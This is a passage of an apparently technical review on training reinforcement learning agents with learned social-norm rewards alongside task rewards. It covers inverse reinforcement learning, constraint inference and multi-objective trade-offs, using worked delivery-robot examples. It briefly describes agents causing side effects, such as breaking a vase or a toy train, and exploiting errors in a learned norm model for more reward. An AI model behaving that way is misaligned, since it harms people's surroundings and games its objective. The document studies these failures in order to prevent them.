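# Combining learned social norms with task reward in reinforcement learning agents

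## Two objectives, one given and one learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can. The designers decide how the score is calculated. It usually measures how well the agent does its assigned job, and this part of the score is called the task reward. For example, a parcel robot earns points for reaching the right door. People on the street also expect the robot to stay off the flower beds, let a wheelchair pass and leave other people's belongings where they are, but the score usually doesn't include these expectations.

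One remedy is to add a second score for acceptable behaviour, the norm reward, which designers derive from evidence about what people accept instead of writing it by hand. The evidence may be demonstrations (recordings of a person, or a program standing in for one, behaving well), corrections a person gives during training, or a language model's judgements. A learning algorithm turns this evidence into a norm model, a function that scores behaviour or marks some of it as forbidden. The agent then has two objectives. The task reward is exactly what the designers wrote, including any omissions, while the norm reward is an estimate that can miss violations (actions that break the intended norm) or penalise harmless actions.

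### A robot with three routes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment; a set of actions; the probability of each next state, given the current state and action; and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice can be fixed, or random with a set probability for each action. Following a policy from start to finish produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many researchers discount later rewards. For example, in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount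 factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

For example, a delivery robot on a small grid might earn 10 for arriving and lose 1 for every step, without discounting. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses two flower-bed cells. A paved route around the bed takes 7 steps. A gravel route takes 9 steps and harms nothing, but people seldom use it, only because it is long. A norm model trained on how people walk there gives −2 for each flower-bed cell.

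| Route | Steps | Task return | Flower-bed cells | Norm return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Paved | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravel | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the task reward alone, the robot drives through the flowers. Its training worked, since this route earns the highest possible return, 6, and the task reward doesn't penalize crushing flowers.

### Why the task reward leaves things out

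*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave what is now the standard example of an incomplete objective. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest. Even a tiny gain on the task can then justify a large disruption elsewhere. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalise breaking it, but there are many similar hazards to anticipate, such as shorting out a socket or damaging a wall. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a simulated test environment for such side effects, likewise starts from the premise that there are usually more of them than anyone can list.

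People know that robots shouldn't break vases, but they forget to mention it when they specify a job. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, offer an explanation that seems right. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and they rarely think to mention a preference that is already satisfied. The vase, for example, is intact because everyone has been walking round it. The omissions therefore cluster in the norms that people follow most reliably, and taking more care would not remove them.

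Recent evidence suggests that agents do not pick up these norms just by learning the task. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning agents in a simulated game between pedestrians and vehicles. One optimised only the task reward, while the other was also rewarded for being predictable, aligning its values with the other party's and taking account of which side had the advantage. Only the second agent showed the coordination patterns typical of successful human pairs. The experimenters wrote the extra reward terms themselves, so the result supports having a second reward but leaves open whether an agent can learn one.

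Like the delivery robot, large language models often complete a task without following unwritten norms, even though they know a great deal about manners. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners in 550 simulated household and street scenes. In each scene, the planner could reach its goal while either following or breaking a norm that the instructions did not mention, such as using the crosswalk. The planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. When the experimenters stated the specific rule, compliance rose to 63.8%. These planners are not reinforcement learning agents, and a written goal stands in for the task reward.

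The *NormAct* experiments also bear on the most obvious alternative to learning norms, which is to write them down in bulk. With Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, Zhao and colleagues retrieved the five best-matching entries for each scene from NormBank, a collection of some 150,000 social norms. Compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%, whereas a plain description of the relevant objects and people, with no norm included, raised it to 67.1%. The researchers did not separately check whether the retrieved entries were relevant, so poor retrieval may explain part of the small gain. Still, a long list of norms evidently does not help much if the agent cannot tell which one applies to the scene.

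Another approach is a blanket rule that the agent should do its task and change nothing else. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that an agent penalised for any departure from the initial state will also resist changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway. Shah and colleagues tested a version of this rule in a toy world where a model train circles a track, and the agent immediately broke the train because a broken train stays in place. A subtler rule, which penalises the agent for making states of the world unreachable, protected the train. It failed when the unstated wish was for the agent to put a fresh battery in the train before it stopped, because a used battery can't be restored and the rule therefore penalised using one.

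Only people's preferences distinguish the broken vase from the spent battery, and information about those preferences has to come from people. Based on these results, I think this is a fairly strong argument for learning norms.

Shah and colleagues' method infers what people care about from the state they leave a room in. In experiments, a robot using the method avoided breaking a vase and kept a train running. But when the vase stood far from any path the simulated resident would have taken, the room's state gave no evidence about vases, and the robot walked over it. These experiments took place in tiny simulated worlds whose workings the robot knew and whose relevant features the researchers had coded by hand.

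### Two numbers instead of one

With two objectives, the reward at each step becomes a vector with one number per objective, and so does the return. The robot's short route has the return (6, −4), the paved route (3, 0) and the gravel route (1, 0). Noothigattu and colleagues describe an agent that observes some components of the reward as it acts but can learn one hidden component only from demonstrations.

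Vectors, unlike single numbers, often cannot be ranked from worst to best. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard way of comparing them. One policy Pareto-dominates another if its return is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The set of all such policies is the Pareto front.

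Of the three routes, paved dominates gravel because it scores 3 against 1 on the task and ties on the norm. Neither short nor paved dominates the other, so both are Pareto-optimal. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) also describes a weaker standard, which a policy meets if no other policy is strictly better on every objective. Gravel meets this standard because of the tie, although a designer would have no reason to choose it over paved.

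Even driving through the flower bed is Pareto-optimal in this example, because no other route gets the robot to the door as quickly. Pareto-optimality only rules out wasteful options, so someone still has to decide whether sparing the flowers is worth three extra steps. The simplest way to do this is with a trade-off weight, a number by which the designer multiplies the norm reward before adding it to the task reward. With a weight of 1, the totals are 2, 3 and 1, and the robot takes the paving.

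Keeping the two scores separate is useful even if they are eventually added together. Hayes and colleagues object to the common practice of merging everything into one hand-written score, training the agent, and adjusting the score until the behaviour seems tolerable. They call this process semi-blind because the engineer sees only the few compromises that the chosen scores produce. It also leaves engineers to decide trade-offs that belong to the people affected, and it makes mistakes hard to diagnose. If a robot hits a vase, an engineer with a single score can report only that swerving would have lowered the score by some amount. With separate scores, the engineer can see that swerving would have saved the vase at a slightly higher risk of bumping into the dog, and can then check whether the robot's risk estimate was wrong or the designers misjudged the risk's importance. *Toward Virtuous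 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts vector rewards for much the same reason, to keep ethical trade-offs visible.

When the norm is learned, there is another reason to keep its score separate from the task reward. If the robot crosses the flowers, the norm model may have failed to recognise the flower bed, or it may have recognised it but been outweighed by the task reward. These failures need different fixes, and the designer cannot tell from a merged score which one occurred.

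### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally stated the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does. This is a reason to learn a reward function instead of training the robot to copy people's moves directly. A copied move such as "turn left at this corner" is useful only at that corner, while a learned penalty of 2 per flower-bed cell might be useful on any street, provided that the estimate is right.

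Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every trajectory optimal, so it is consistent with anything a person does. People are also inconsistent, so a method that assumes perfect demonstrations may find no reward that fits their behaviour well.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by predicting a probability for each trajectory. They describe a trajectory by counting its features, such as steps taken or flower-bed cells crossed, and its return is a weighted sum of the counts. They then require the predicted trajectories to match the demonstrators' average counts. Many probability distributions would do so. From among them Ziebart and colleagues take the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread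 one, which adds no preference beyond what the match demands. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form:

P(trajectory) = exp(return of the trajectory) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(return) over all trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7.

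Suppose people walk to the same door with the same step cost as the robot. If they cared about nothing else, the returns of 6, 3 and 1 would send about 95% of them across the flowers, 5% along the paving and fewer than 1% along the gravel. Now suppose that in 100 recorded walks, 24 people cross the bed, 67 take the paving and 9 take the gravel. On average they step on 0.48 flower-bed cells per walk. The algorithm searches for the penalty that makes these walks most probable, and it does so by comparing predicted with observed counts:

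- With no penalty, the model predicts 1.89 flower-bed cells per walk, far too many.
- With a penalty of 1 per cell, it predicts 1.41.
- With a penalty of 2, it predicts 0.49, and the fit is almost exact.

A norm reward of −2 could come from this calculation, which held the step cost fixed and fitted only what was missing. The approach is similar to constraint inference, where a learner already knows the reward that demonstrators pursue and infers what they avoid.

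The zero reward is no longer a good explanation, because under it all three routes would be equally popular. But the walks still fit more than one reward. Every route reaches the door, so the 10 points for arriving raise all three returns equally and don't affect the probabilities, which means they can't be inferred from any number of walks. A bonus of 4 for any route that avoids the bed also fits the walks just as well as a penalty of 2 on each of the bed's two cells. Finally, the 24 crossings could come from a population in which everyone crosses by mistake about a quarter of the time, or from one in which a quarter of the people see nothing wrong with walking on flower beds.

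Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. On trips withheld from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. This modest gain indicates that people's routes reflect preferences other than speed. Few of the early norm-learning experiments had human data of this kind. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), for example, used 50 demonstrations from another trained program to teach an agent to rescue people in a simulated fire. Such a program follows one known objective, so it is easier to learn from than people are.

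The maximum-entropy model must be adjusted when actions have uncertain outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied in the probabilities of those outcomes and assumed that chance has little effect on how people behave. Shah and colleagues used a later variant that applies the same idea to each choice of action. In this variant, the demonstrator picks almost at random when the options promise similar returns, and nearly always picks the best one when it is clearly better. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the original model for cases in which no single reward function is clearly the best explanation.

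Using recorded walks to train a robot to keep off the flowers takes several steps. Designers have to separate the norm from the task in the recordings, since people who demonstrate a norm are nearly always doing some task as well, and then learn the norm from what remains. They combine it with the task reward, either by adding the two or by policy orchestration, which switches between a task policy and a norm policy, and they need a way to resolve conflicts between the two objectives. Then they have to test whether the agent still follows the norm in places the recordings didn't cover, and when it can get more task reward by exploiting errors in the norm model.

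## Separating the norm from the task in what people demonstrate

A recording of someone walking to a door while avoiding the flowers doesn't show which parts of the walk served the task and which served the norm. Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to the whole walk, so that reward combines the goal of reaching the door with the reluctance to step on the flowers. Separating the two is an identification problem because several splits may fit the data equally well, and more recordings of the same kind won't show which is right.

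The delivery example shows how little one choice reveals. Suppose the gravel route is closed, and a walker takes the 7-step paved route instead of the 4-step route across two flower-bed cells. If each step costs her *s*, each flower-bed cell costs her *p*, and she picks the cheaper route, then

7s < 4s + 2p, so p > 1.5s

Her choice shows only that *p*, her penalty for a flower-bed cell, is more than 1.5 times *s*, her penalty for a step. It could be 1.6 times *s* or 1,000 times. If the learner doesn't know *s*, *p* could even be zero, because someone who enjoys walking has a negative *s* and would take the longer route anyway. Knowing that *s* is 1 rules out this explanation and means that *p* must be above 1.5.

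### A blended reward in Pac-Man

Noothigattu and colleagues published a quantitative example in 2018 using the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. For a short time after swallowing a special capsule, the player can also eat the ghosts for extra points. The norm was not to eat the ghosts.

Their demonstrator was a program trained on the game's own reward with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error, then fitted a reward to 100 of its games. As a check on the method, they also fitted one to 100 games by a program trained on the game's reward alone.

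| Event | Game's reward | Fitted weight without the norm (thousandths) | Fitted weight with the norm (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.44 | +2.84 |
| Winning | +500 | +138.80 | +55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +282.49 | −970.59 |
| Losing | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

A pure norm reward would have a negative weight for eating ghosts and zero weight for everything else. The fitted reward in the last column penalises eating ghosts heavily, but it also gives positive weight to eating dots and winning and negative weight to losing, because the demonstrator's training had rewarded both good play and not eating ghosts.

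Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to this mixture. They draw on a branch of philosophy that studies what moral, prudential and other standards have in common. On their account, morality and self-interest are separate domains. The task reward can supply the standard for an agent's self-interest, but only a distinct moral reward could supply the standard for morality. The Pac-Man reward belongs to neither domain, so they see no principled basis for calling behaviour trained on it moral. (They give the weight for winning as 0.5507, ten times the figure in the 2018 study, which makes the task's share of the blend look larger than it was.)

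The natural defence of a blended reward is that it only has to produce good behaviour. When Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent on the blended reward alone, it averaged 1,268.52 points over 100 games and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370, so the agent played close to the best the norm allows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) supports this defence with the general point that whether an ambiguity in a learned reward does harm depends on how the reward is used. Judging the agent doesn't require a moral reward inside it either, since the experimenters did so by counting the ghosts it ate.

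But the defence works only while the job stays the same. A reward fitted to people's walks to the bakery includes their wish to reach the bakery, so a robot sent to the school would still earn points for stopping at the bakery. If designers add this blended reward to the task reward, the task also counts twice, and the trade-off weight no longer measures the norm against the task. Knoks and Slavkovik's objection is therefore weak against the Pac-Man agent but much stronger against reusing its reward for another job.

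Subtracting the game's reward from the blended one does not isolate the norm. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so fitted weights have no natural scale. Here, each set of weights forms a vector of length 1. Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled the blended weights to roughly the same total size as the game's rewards before using them. Subtracting the game's rewards from the rescaled weights leaves about −7 for a dot, −447 for winning, −1,130 for eating a ghost and +276 for losing, so the supposed norm would reward the agent for losing.

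The relative sizes of the fitted weights were also wrong. Even the fit without the norm made losing almost seven times as bad as winning is good, although the game treats them as equal and opposite. The researchers judged those weights almost equivalent to the true ones in the best policies they produce, which is a much weaker requirement than getting each weight right. It is safer to hold the known task reward fixed while fitting, as the earlier flower-bed calculation did with the step cost.

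### Different rewards, same behaviour

Fixing the task reward settles the scale but leaves another ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards along the way to speed up its training. Careless hints can teach the agent to collect the hints and neglect the job. One kind of hint is always harmless. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

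F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting (γ = 1), the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so the additions along a route sum to the last state's potential minus the first's. That sum is the same for every route between the same two states, so the ranking of routes doesn't change.

This guarantee is useful to a designer, but it is a nuisance for anyone trying to infer a reward. Take the penalty of 2 on each of the two flower-bed cells. Now give the first cell a potential of 2, the second a potential of 4 and everything else 0:

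| Move | Original norm reward | Shaped norm reward |
|---|---|---|
| Onto the first flower-bed cell | −2 | 0 |
| On to the second | −2 | 0 |
| Off the bed, onto the pavement | 0 | −4 |
| Whole crossing | −4 | −4 |

The shaped version gives no penalty for treading on the flowers and a penalty of 4 for stepping back onto the pavement. A walker who turns round after the first cell loses 2 under either version. Nobody could distinguish the two versions using only recordings of walks between fixed points, but an engineer who inspected the shaped one might conclude that the robot had learned to avoid pavements.

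Designers can rule out such oddities by making the norm reward depend only on chosen features, such as the number of flower-bed cells crossed, but they then have to know in advance what the norm is about. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends the 1999 result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. It also cites earlier findings that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

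### Habits, inability and rules that people break

A learner that knows the task reward will attribute any behavior the task doesn't explain to the norm. But people's behavior also reflects their habits and what they are physically able to do. Someone in a wheelchair never takes the steps, and a learner that mistakes this for a rule against stairs will forbid them to a robot that could climb them.

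*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes the same error in a recent method that trains safety filters for simulated vehicles and other machines. The method compares the demonstrator with a reference controller that ignores safety. If the demonstrator departs from the reference for a reason other than safety, the method classes the harmless states the demonstrator avoided as unsafe.

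The demonstrator's ability affects the result even when the demonstrator has no such quirks. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal constraint learner recovers both the failures and every state from which failure has become unavoidable in the worst case. For a driver near a crosswalk, this includes being too close at too high a speed. How close is too close depends on the brakes as well as the norm, so a car with better brakes that learned this constraint would be needlessly cautious.

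Rules that people commonly break cause the opposite error. Suppose that 95 of 100 people cut across a similar bed despite a "keep off" sign. The earlier model predicts that share with no penalty, so the fitted penalty is about zero. This would be true even if all 100 agreed that people shouldn't cross, because their walks show what they do, not what they approve of.

Most methods deal with this gap by making an assumption about the demonstrations. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) require safe demonstrations and name this as one of their method's main limitations. Noothigattu and colleagues report that Wu and Lin (2017) assume only that most of the examples are ethical. Even this milder assumption fails for the sign by the flower bed, where a learner needs other evidence, such as people's judgements of the behaviour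 they see.

### One norm, several errands

Recordings of different tasks help because the task changes while the norm stays the same. Suppose the walker who accepted three extra steps to spare the flowers runs another errand. This time going round the bed would add 12 steps, and she cuts across two cells instead. If a step costs 1, her first walk implies a penalty per cell above 1.5, and her second implies one below 6. Further errands with detours of intermediate length would narrow the range.

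Watching people run different errands also helps a learner locate the norm. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the demonstrator's cost function is known, and treat any lower-cost trajectory as unsafe, since otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. If someone keeps to the paved walk, the learner can infer that at least one cell on the short route is off limits, but not which one. If the walker steps on one of those cells during another errand, the learner can conclude that the cell is allowed and suspect the rest.

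Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turned this idea into a method for larger problems. It alternates between two steps:

- For each task, it trains an agent to earn as much of the known task reward as the current guess at the constraint allows.
- It then revises the guess so that it penalises these agents as heavily as possible compared with the demonstrators.

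High-reward behaviour that the demonstrators avoided may violate a norm. With demonstrations of only one task, a method that infers norms this way easily forbids too much. Agents trained in the usual way keep some randomness and occasionally visit every reachable state, so the constraint that best distinguishes them from the demonstrators forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. With several tasks, the states that one demonstrator has no reason to visit are often on another's route, so the constraint is less likely to forbid them.

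Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but doing so counted as a violation. Other programs, trained with the true walls, supplied the demonstrations for ten tasks with different starts and goals. A constraint learned from one task contained spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them, or taking their maximum, also failed. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks roughly reproduced the maze.

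Kim and colleagues show that recovering a constraint exactly requires as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, each giving up some task reward to respect the constraint. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves would need 400 demonstrators. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal and settle for a guarantee about averages. With enough tasks drawn at random from one population, the resulting agents will be about as safe as the demonstrators, on average over new tasks from that population. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the episode length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

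A learner that represents a norm as a penalty faces a further obstacle if the norm is a limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that one shared penalty may be unable to explain what people do in two tasks, even when the learner knows both task rewards. For example, suppose people allow themselves one flower-bed cell per trip. On one trip, they step on a single cell to save one step, so the penalty must be below 1. On another, they refuse to step on a second cell even though it would save five steps, so the penalty must be above 5, which no penalty that fits the first trip can be.

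In simulated grids with limits on visits to certain cells, Lindner and colleagues gave one inverse reinforcement learning method the demonstrators' true rewards and had it learn a shared penalty. The method still produced unsafe policies. Kim and colleagues reply that Lindner and colleagues' proof does not cover their own method, because although their tasks share the same constraint, they scale the penalty separately for each task. A designer who adds a learned norm reward to a new task can't assume that the old scale still works.

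All of this requires knowing the demonstrators' goals. In Pac-Man, the demonstrator and the agent had the same goal of scoring points, but the people a delivery robot watches have their own errands. Lindner and colleagues avoid the need to know these goals by describing each demonstrator with average totals of features, such as speed or distance from other cars. If the norm limits these averages, then anyone who alternates between two acceptable ways of behaving also stays within the limit. The agent can therefore choose whichever mixture of the demonstrated behaviours best serves its own task.

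In a driving simulator with synthetic demonstrators, this method satisfied the constraints throughout and achieved high returns after about 200 demonstrations. When the search found no acceptable policy, the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward.

Kim and colleagues object that the method treats everything unseen as unsafe, so the agent might do very badly at a new task. Lindner and colleagues have a good theoretical answer. For any policy outside their set, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy, so a learner can't safely go further without extra assumptions, such as knowing the demonstrators' rewards. How much this caution hurts performance in practice varies, and *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes the method as unsuitable for the environments it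 tests.

Varying the task does not help separate a norm from a habit that people keep across tasks. If everyone keeps to the pavement out of routine, whether they are going to the bakery or the school, the learner will probably learn the routine as a norm.

### The same errand with the norm switched off

Matched demonstrations can separate the norm from the task. Someone records the same people doing the same task, once when the norm applies and once when it doesn't. Comparing the recordings cancels out whatever affects both equally, including routine.

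Suppose the earlier 100 walks, 24 of them across the bed and 67 along the paving, took place in June. In January the bed is bare soil, and 71 of 100 people cross it, 26 take the paving and 3 take the gravel. If only the step penalty mattered, about 95 would cross, so something other than the flowers keeps some people on the paving.

The odds of people crossing the bed rather than taking the paving fell from 71:26 in January to 24:67 in June, a factor of about 7.6. In the maximum-entropy model, each point changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7, so the drop corresponds to 2 points for the two cells together, or 1 per cell. Subtracting only the known step cost gave a penalty of 2 per cell, so half of that supposed norm was routine. The comparison would be unreliable if anything else that affects the choice changed with the season. For example, mud in January would keep people off the bed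 and make the norm look weaker than it is.

*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, uses demonstrations with this kind of contrast. A simulated waiter crosses a room to reach the kitchen. It should approach a guest who wants a drink and keep away from one who doesn't, so its path past the same guest on the same errand depends on the guest's wishes. The learner fits one reward for the errand, one for each norm, and a function that estimates which norms apply at each moment.

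In a second scenario, a supply car follows a marathon runner past five possible stops. From 500 synthetic trajectories, the car learned to help when the runner needed a break and seldom intruded otherwise. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method helped less often and never learned to distinguish the two situations. Guo and colleagues measured the agents' behavior but not whether each fitted reward was free of the others. They also assumed that demonstrators always comply with the norms and that the learner can observe what determines whether a norm applies.

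The two Pac-Man fits also form a matched pair, although Noothigattu and colleagues intended the fit without the norm only as a check. The weight for eating a ghost, which is the subject of the norm, correctly changed from +282.49 to −970.59. But the weight for losing also shrank in magnitude, from −949.17 to −234.34, though the norm has nothing to do with losing. At least part of this happens because the weight vectors have a fixed length, so a large ghost penalty leaves less room for the other weights. Fitting both sets of games together, with shared task weights and an extra term for only the games with the norm, should avoid that distortion.

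For some norms, there is no acceptable way to record people doing the same task without the norm. People can be recorded walking across a flower bed in winter, when it is bare, but the norm against running into pedestrians always applies to drivers. Designers who want an agent to learn such a norm from behaviour have to rely instead on varied tasks and on what they know of the demonstrators' goals.

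## Inferring what is forbidden when the task reward is known

When the task reward is known, constraint inference only has to explain why people depart from the behavior that would maximize it, such as when they don't take the shortest route to a door. It produces either a set of forbidden states and actions or a function that estimates which ones are forbidden. The agent can then pursue its own task reward while avoiding them.

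### A budget for violations

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. This adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process. One is a cost function c(s, a), which measures how badly action *a* in state *s* violates the norm. The other is a budget α, the highest expected total cost that the designers will accept. The agent has to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ α

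where J(π) is the expected task return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost.

Suppose each flower-bed cell costs 1, so the short route costs 2, and the budget is 0.5 per trip. The delivery robot can meet this budget by crossing the bed with probability 0.25 and otherwise taking the paving. Its average task return is then 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.75, the highest possible within the budget.

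Algorithms often find such a policy with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as a price per unit of cost. They replace the constrained problem with a single objective:

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − α)

The agent looks for the policy that maximises this quantity. Meanwhile, the algorithm raises λ when the agent exceeds the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, when the agent stays under budget. For any fixed λ, the budget only adds a constant, so the agent is maximising task reward minus λ times cost.

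For example, let λ start at 0 and change after each trip by 0.4 times the amount over or under budget. At first the robot crosses the bed. Each crossing exceeds the budget by 1.5 and raises λ by 0.6, so λ is 1.8 after three crossings. The short route is now worth 6 − 2 × 1.8 = 2.4, while the paved route is worth 3, so the robot switches. Each paved trip is 0.5 under budget and lowers λ by 0.2. When λ drops below 1.5, where the two routes tie, the robot crosses again and λ rises again. The robot soon settles into one crossing for every three paved trips, which is exactly what the budget allows.

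With a trade-off weight, the designer chooses the penalty and finds out later how often the robot breaks the norm. If the designer instead sets a budget for the average amount of violation, the algorithm finds the penalty. The right penalty depends on the task. Doubling every task reward, for example, would raise the λ at which the two routes tie from 1.5 to 3, but a budget of 0.5 cells per trip would still allow the same average violation.

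*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint soft if its budget is above the lowest possible cost. A soft constraint permits even actions with a very high cost if they are rare enough to keep the average cost within the budget. That may be tolerable for flower beds but not for collisions with pedestrians, which require a hard constraint with a budget of zero.

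### Forbidding what nobody does

In constraint inference the cost function is the unknown. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model and work out how the probabilities change if a set *C* of states and actions is off limits. Trajectories that enter *C* get probability zero, and the remaining ones become more likely in proportion. The probability of *N* independent demonstrations is

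P(demonstrations | C) = exp(sum of their returns) / Z(C)^N

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(return) over the trajectories that *C* still allows. If *C* rules out even one of the demonstrations, the probability is zero.

The numerator doesn't depend on *C*, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes Z(C) smallest without ruling out anything the demonstrators did. This constraint removes the trajectories that people would most probably have taken if nothing had stopped them.

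Suppose five people walk to the robot's door and all five take the paving. The task returns are 6 for the short route, 3 for the paving and 1 for the gravel.

| Forbidden | Z(C) | Probability of one paved walk | Probability of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 426.2 | 0.047 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Flower bed | 22.8 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Flower bed and gravel | 20.1 | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the flower bed makes the five walks more than two million times as probable. Forbidding the harmless gravel as well raises the probability further, but only by a factor of 1.9. A learner that maximised the likelihood without restriction would therefore always forbid everything that the demonstrators didn't do.

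Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time:

1. List the candidates, each of which forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature of the environment, and discard any that would rule out a demonstration.
2. For each remaining candidate, calculate what share of trajectories would run into it if it were allowed, given the constraints already accepted.
3. Accept the candidate with the largest share.
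4. Stop when the next candidate would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold.

This greedy procedure may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that after any number of steps, the chosen constraints remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the recorded one. If *q* is the share calculated in step 2, accepting the candidate reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − *q*). In the example, 95% of walkers would cross the flower bed, so forbidding it reduces the divergence by 2.93. With the bed forbidden, 12% would cross the gravel, so forbidding that too reduces the divergence by another 0.13.

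Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1 for their experiments. With that value the algorithm would forbid the gravel, but with 0.2 it would stop before doing so. The gain would still be 0.13 if 100 walkers had all taken the paving, because it depends on proportions and not on the number of walks. More recordings still help, because they make a mistaken ban less likely. If the gravel is allowed, there is a 53% chance that none of five walkers will use it, but about 12 of 100 should, and a single one is enough to rule out the ban.

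Their first experiment used 100 synthetic demonstrations on a 9-by-9 grid. The algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

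In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry first fitted a task reward to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, a matched comparison of the kind described earlier. The algorithm then located the obstacle from the new walks alone. It also marked three harmless cells as forbidden and missed some of the obstacle's cells. A lower threshold might have caught the missed cells, but it could also have marked more harmless ones.

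### Replacing the list with a neural network

Checking every state and action is impractical for a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. Scobee and Sastry's method also requires a predefined model of how each action changes the state. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) removed both requirements in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by training a neural network, ζ, to replace the list. For each state and action, ζ gives a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps.

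Training alternates between the agent and the network:

1. Train a policy to earn as much task reward as it can while keeping its expected cost, 1 − ζ, within a very small budget. A Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty. The budget can't be exactly zero, because the network never gives a perfect score and no policy would qualify.
2. Record trajectories from this policy and compare them with the demonstrations.
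3. Adjust the network to raise the scores of the demonstrations and lower the scores of the policy's trajectories.
4. Repeat with the revised network.

The direction of the adjustment in step 3 comes from differentiating the logarithm of Scobee and Sastry's likelihood:

average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's trajectories

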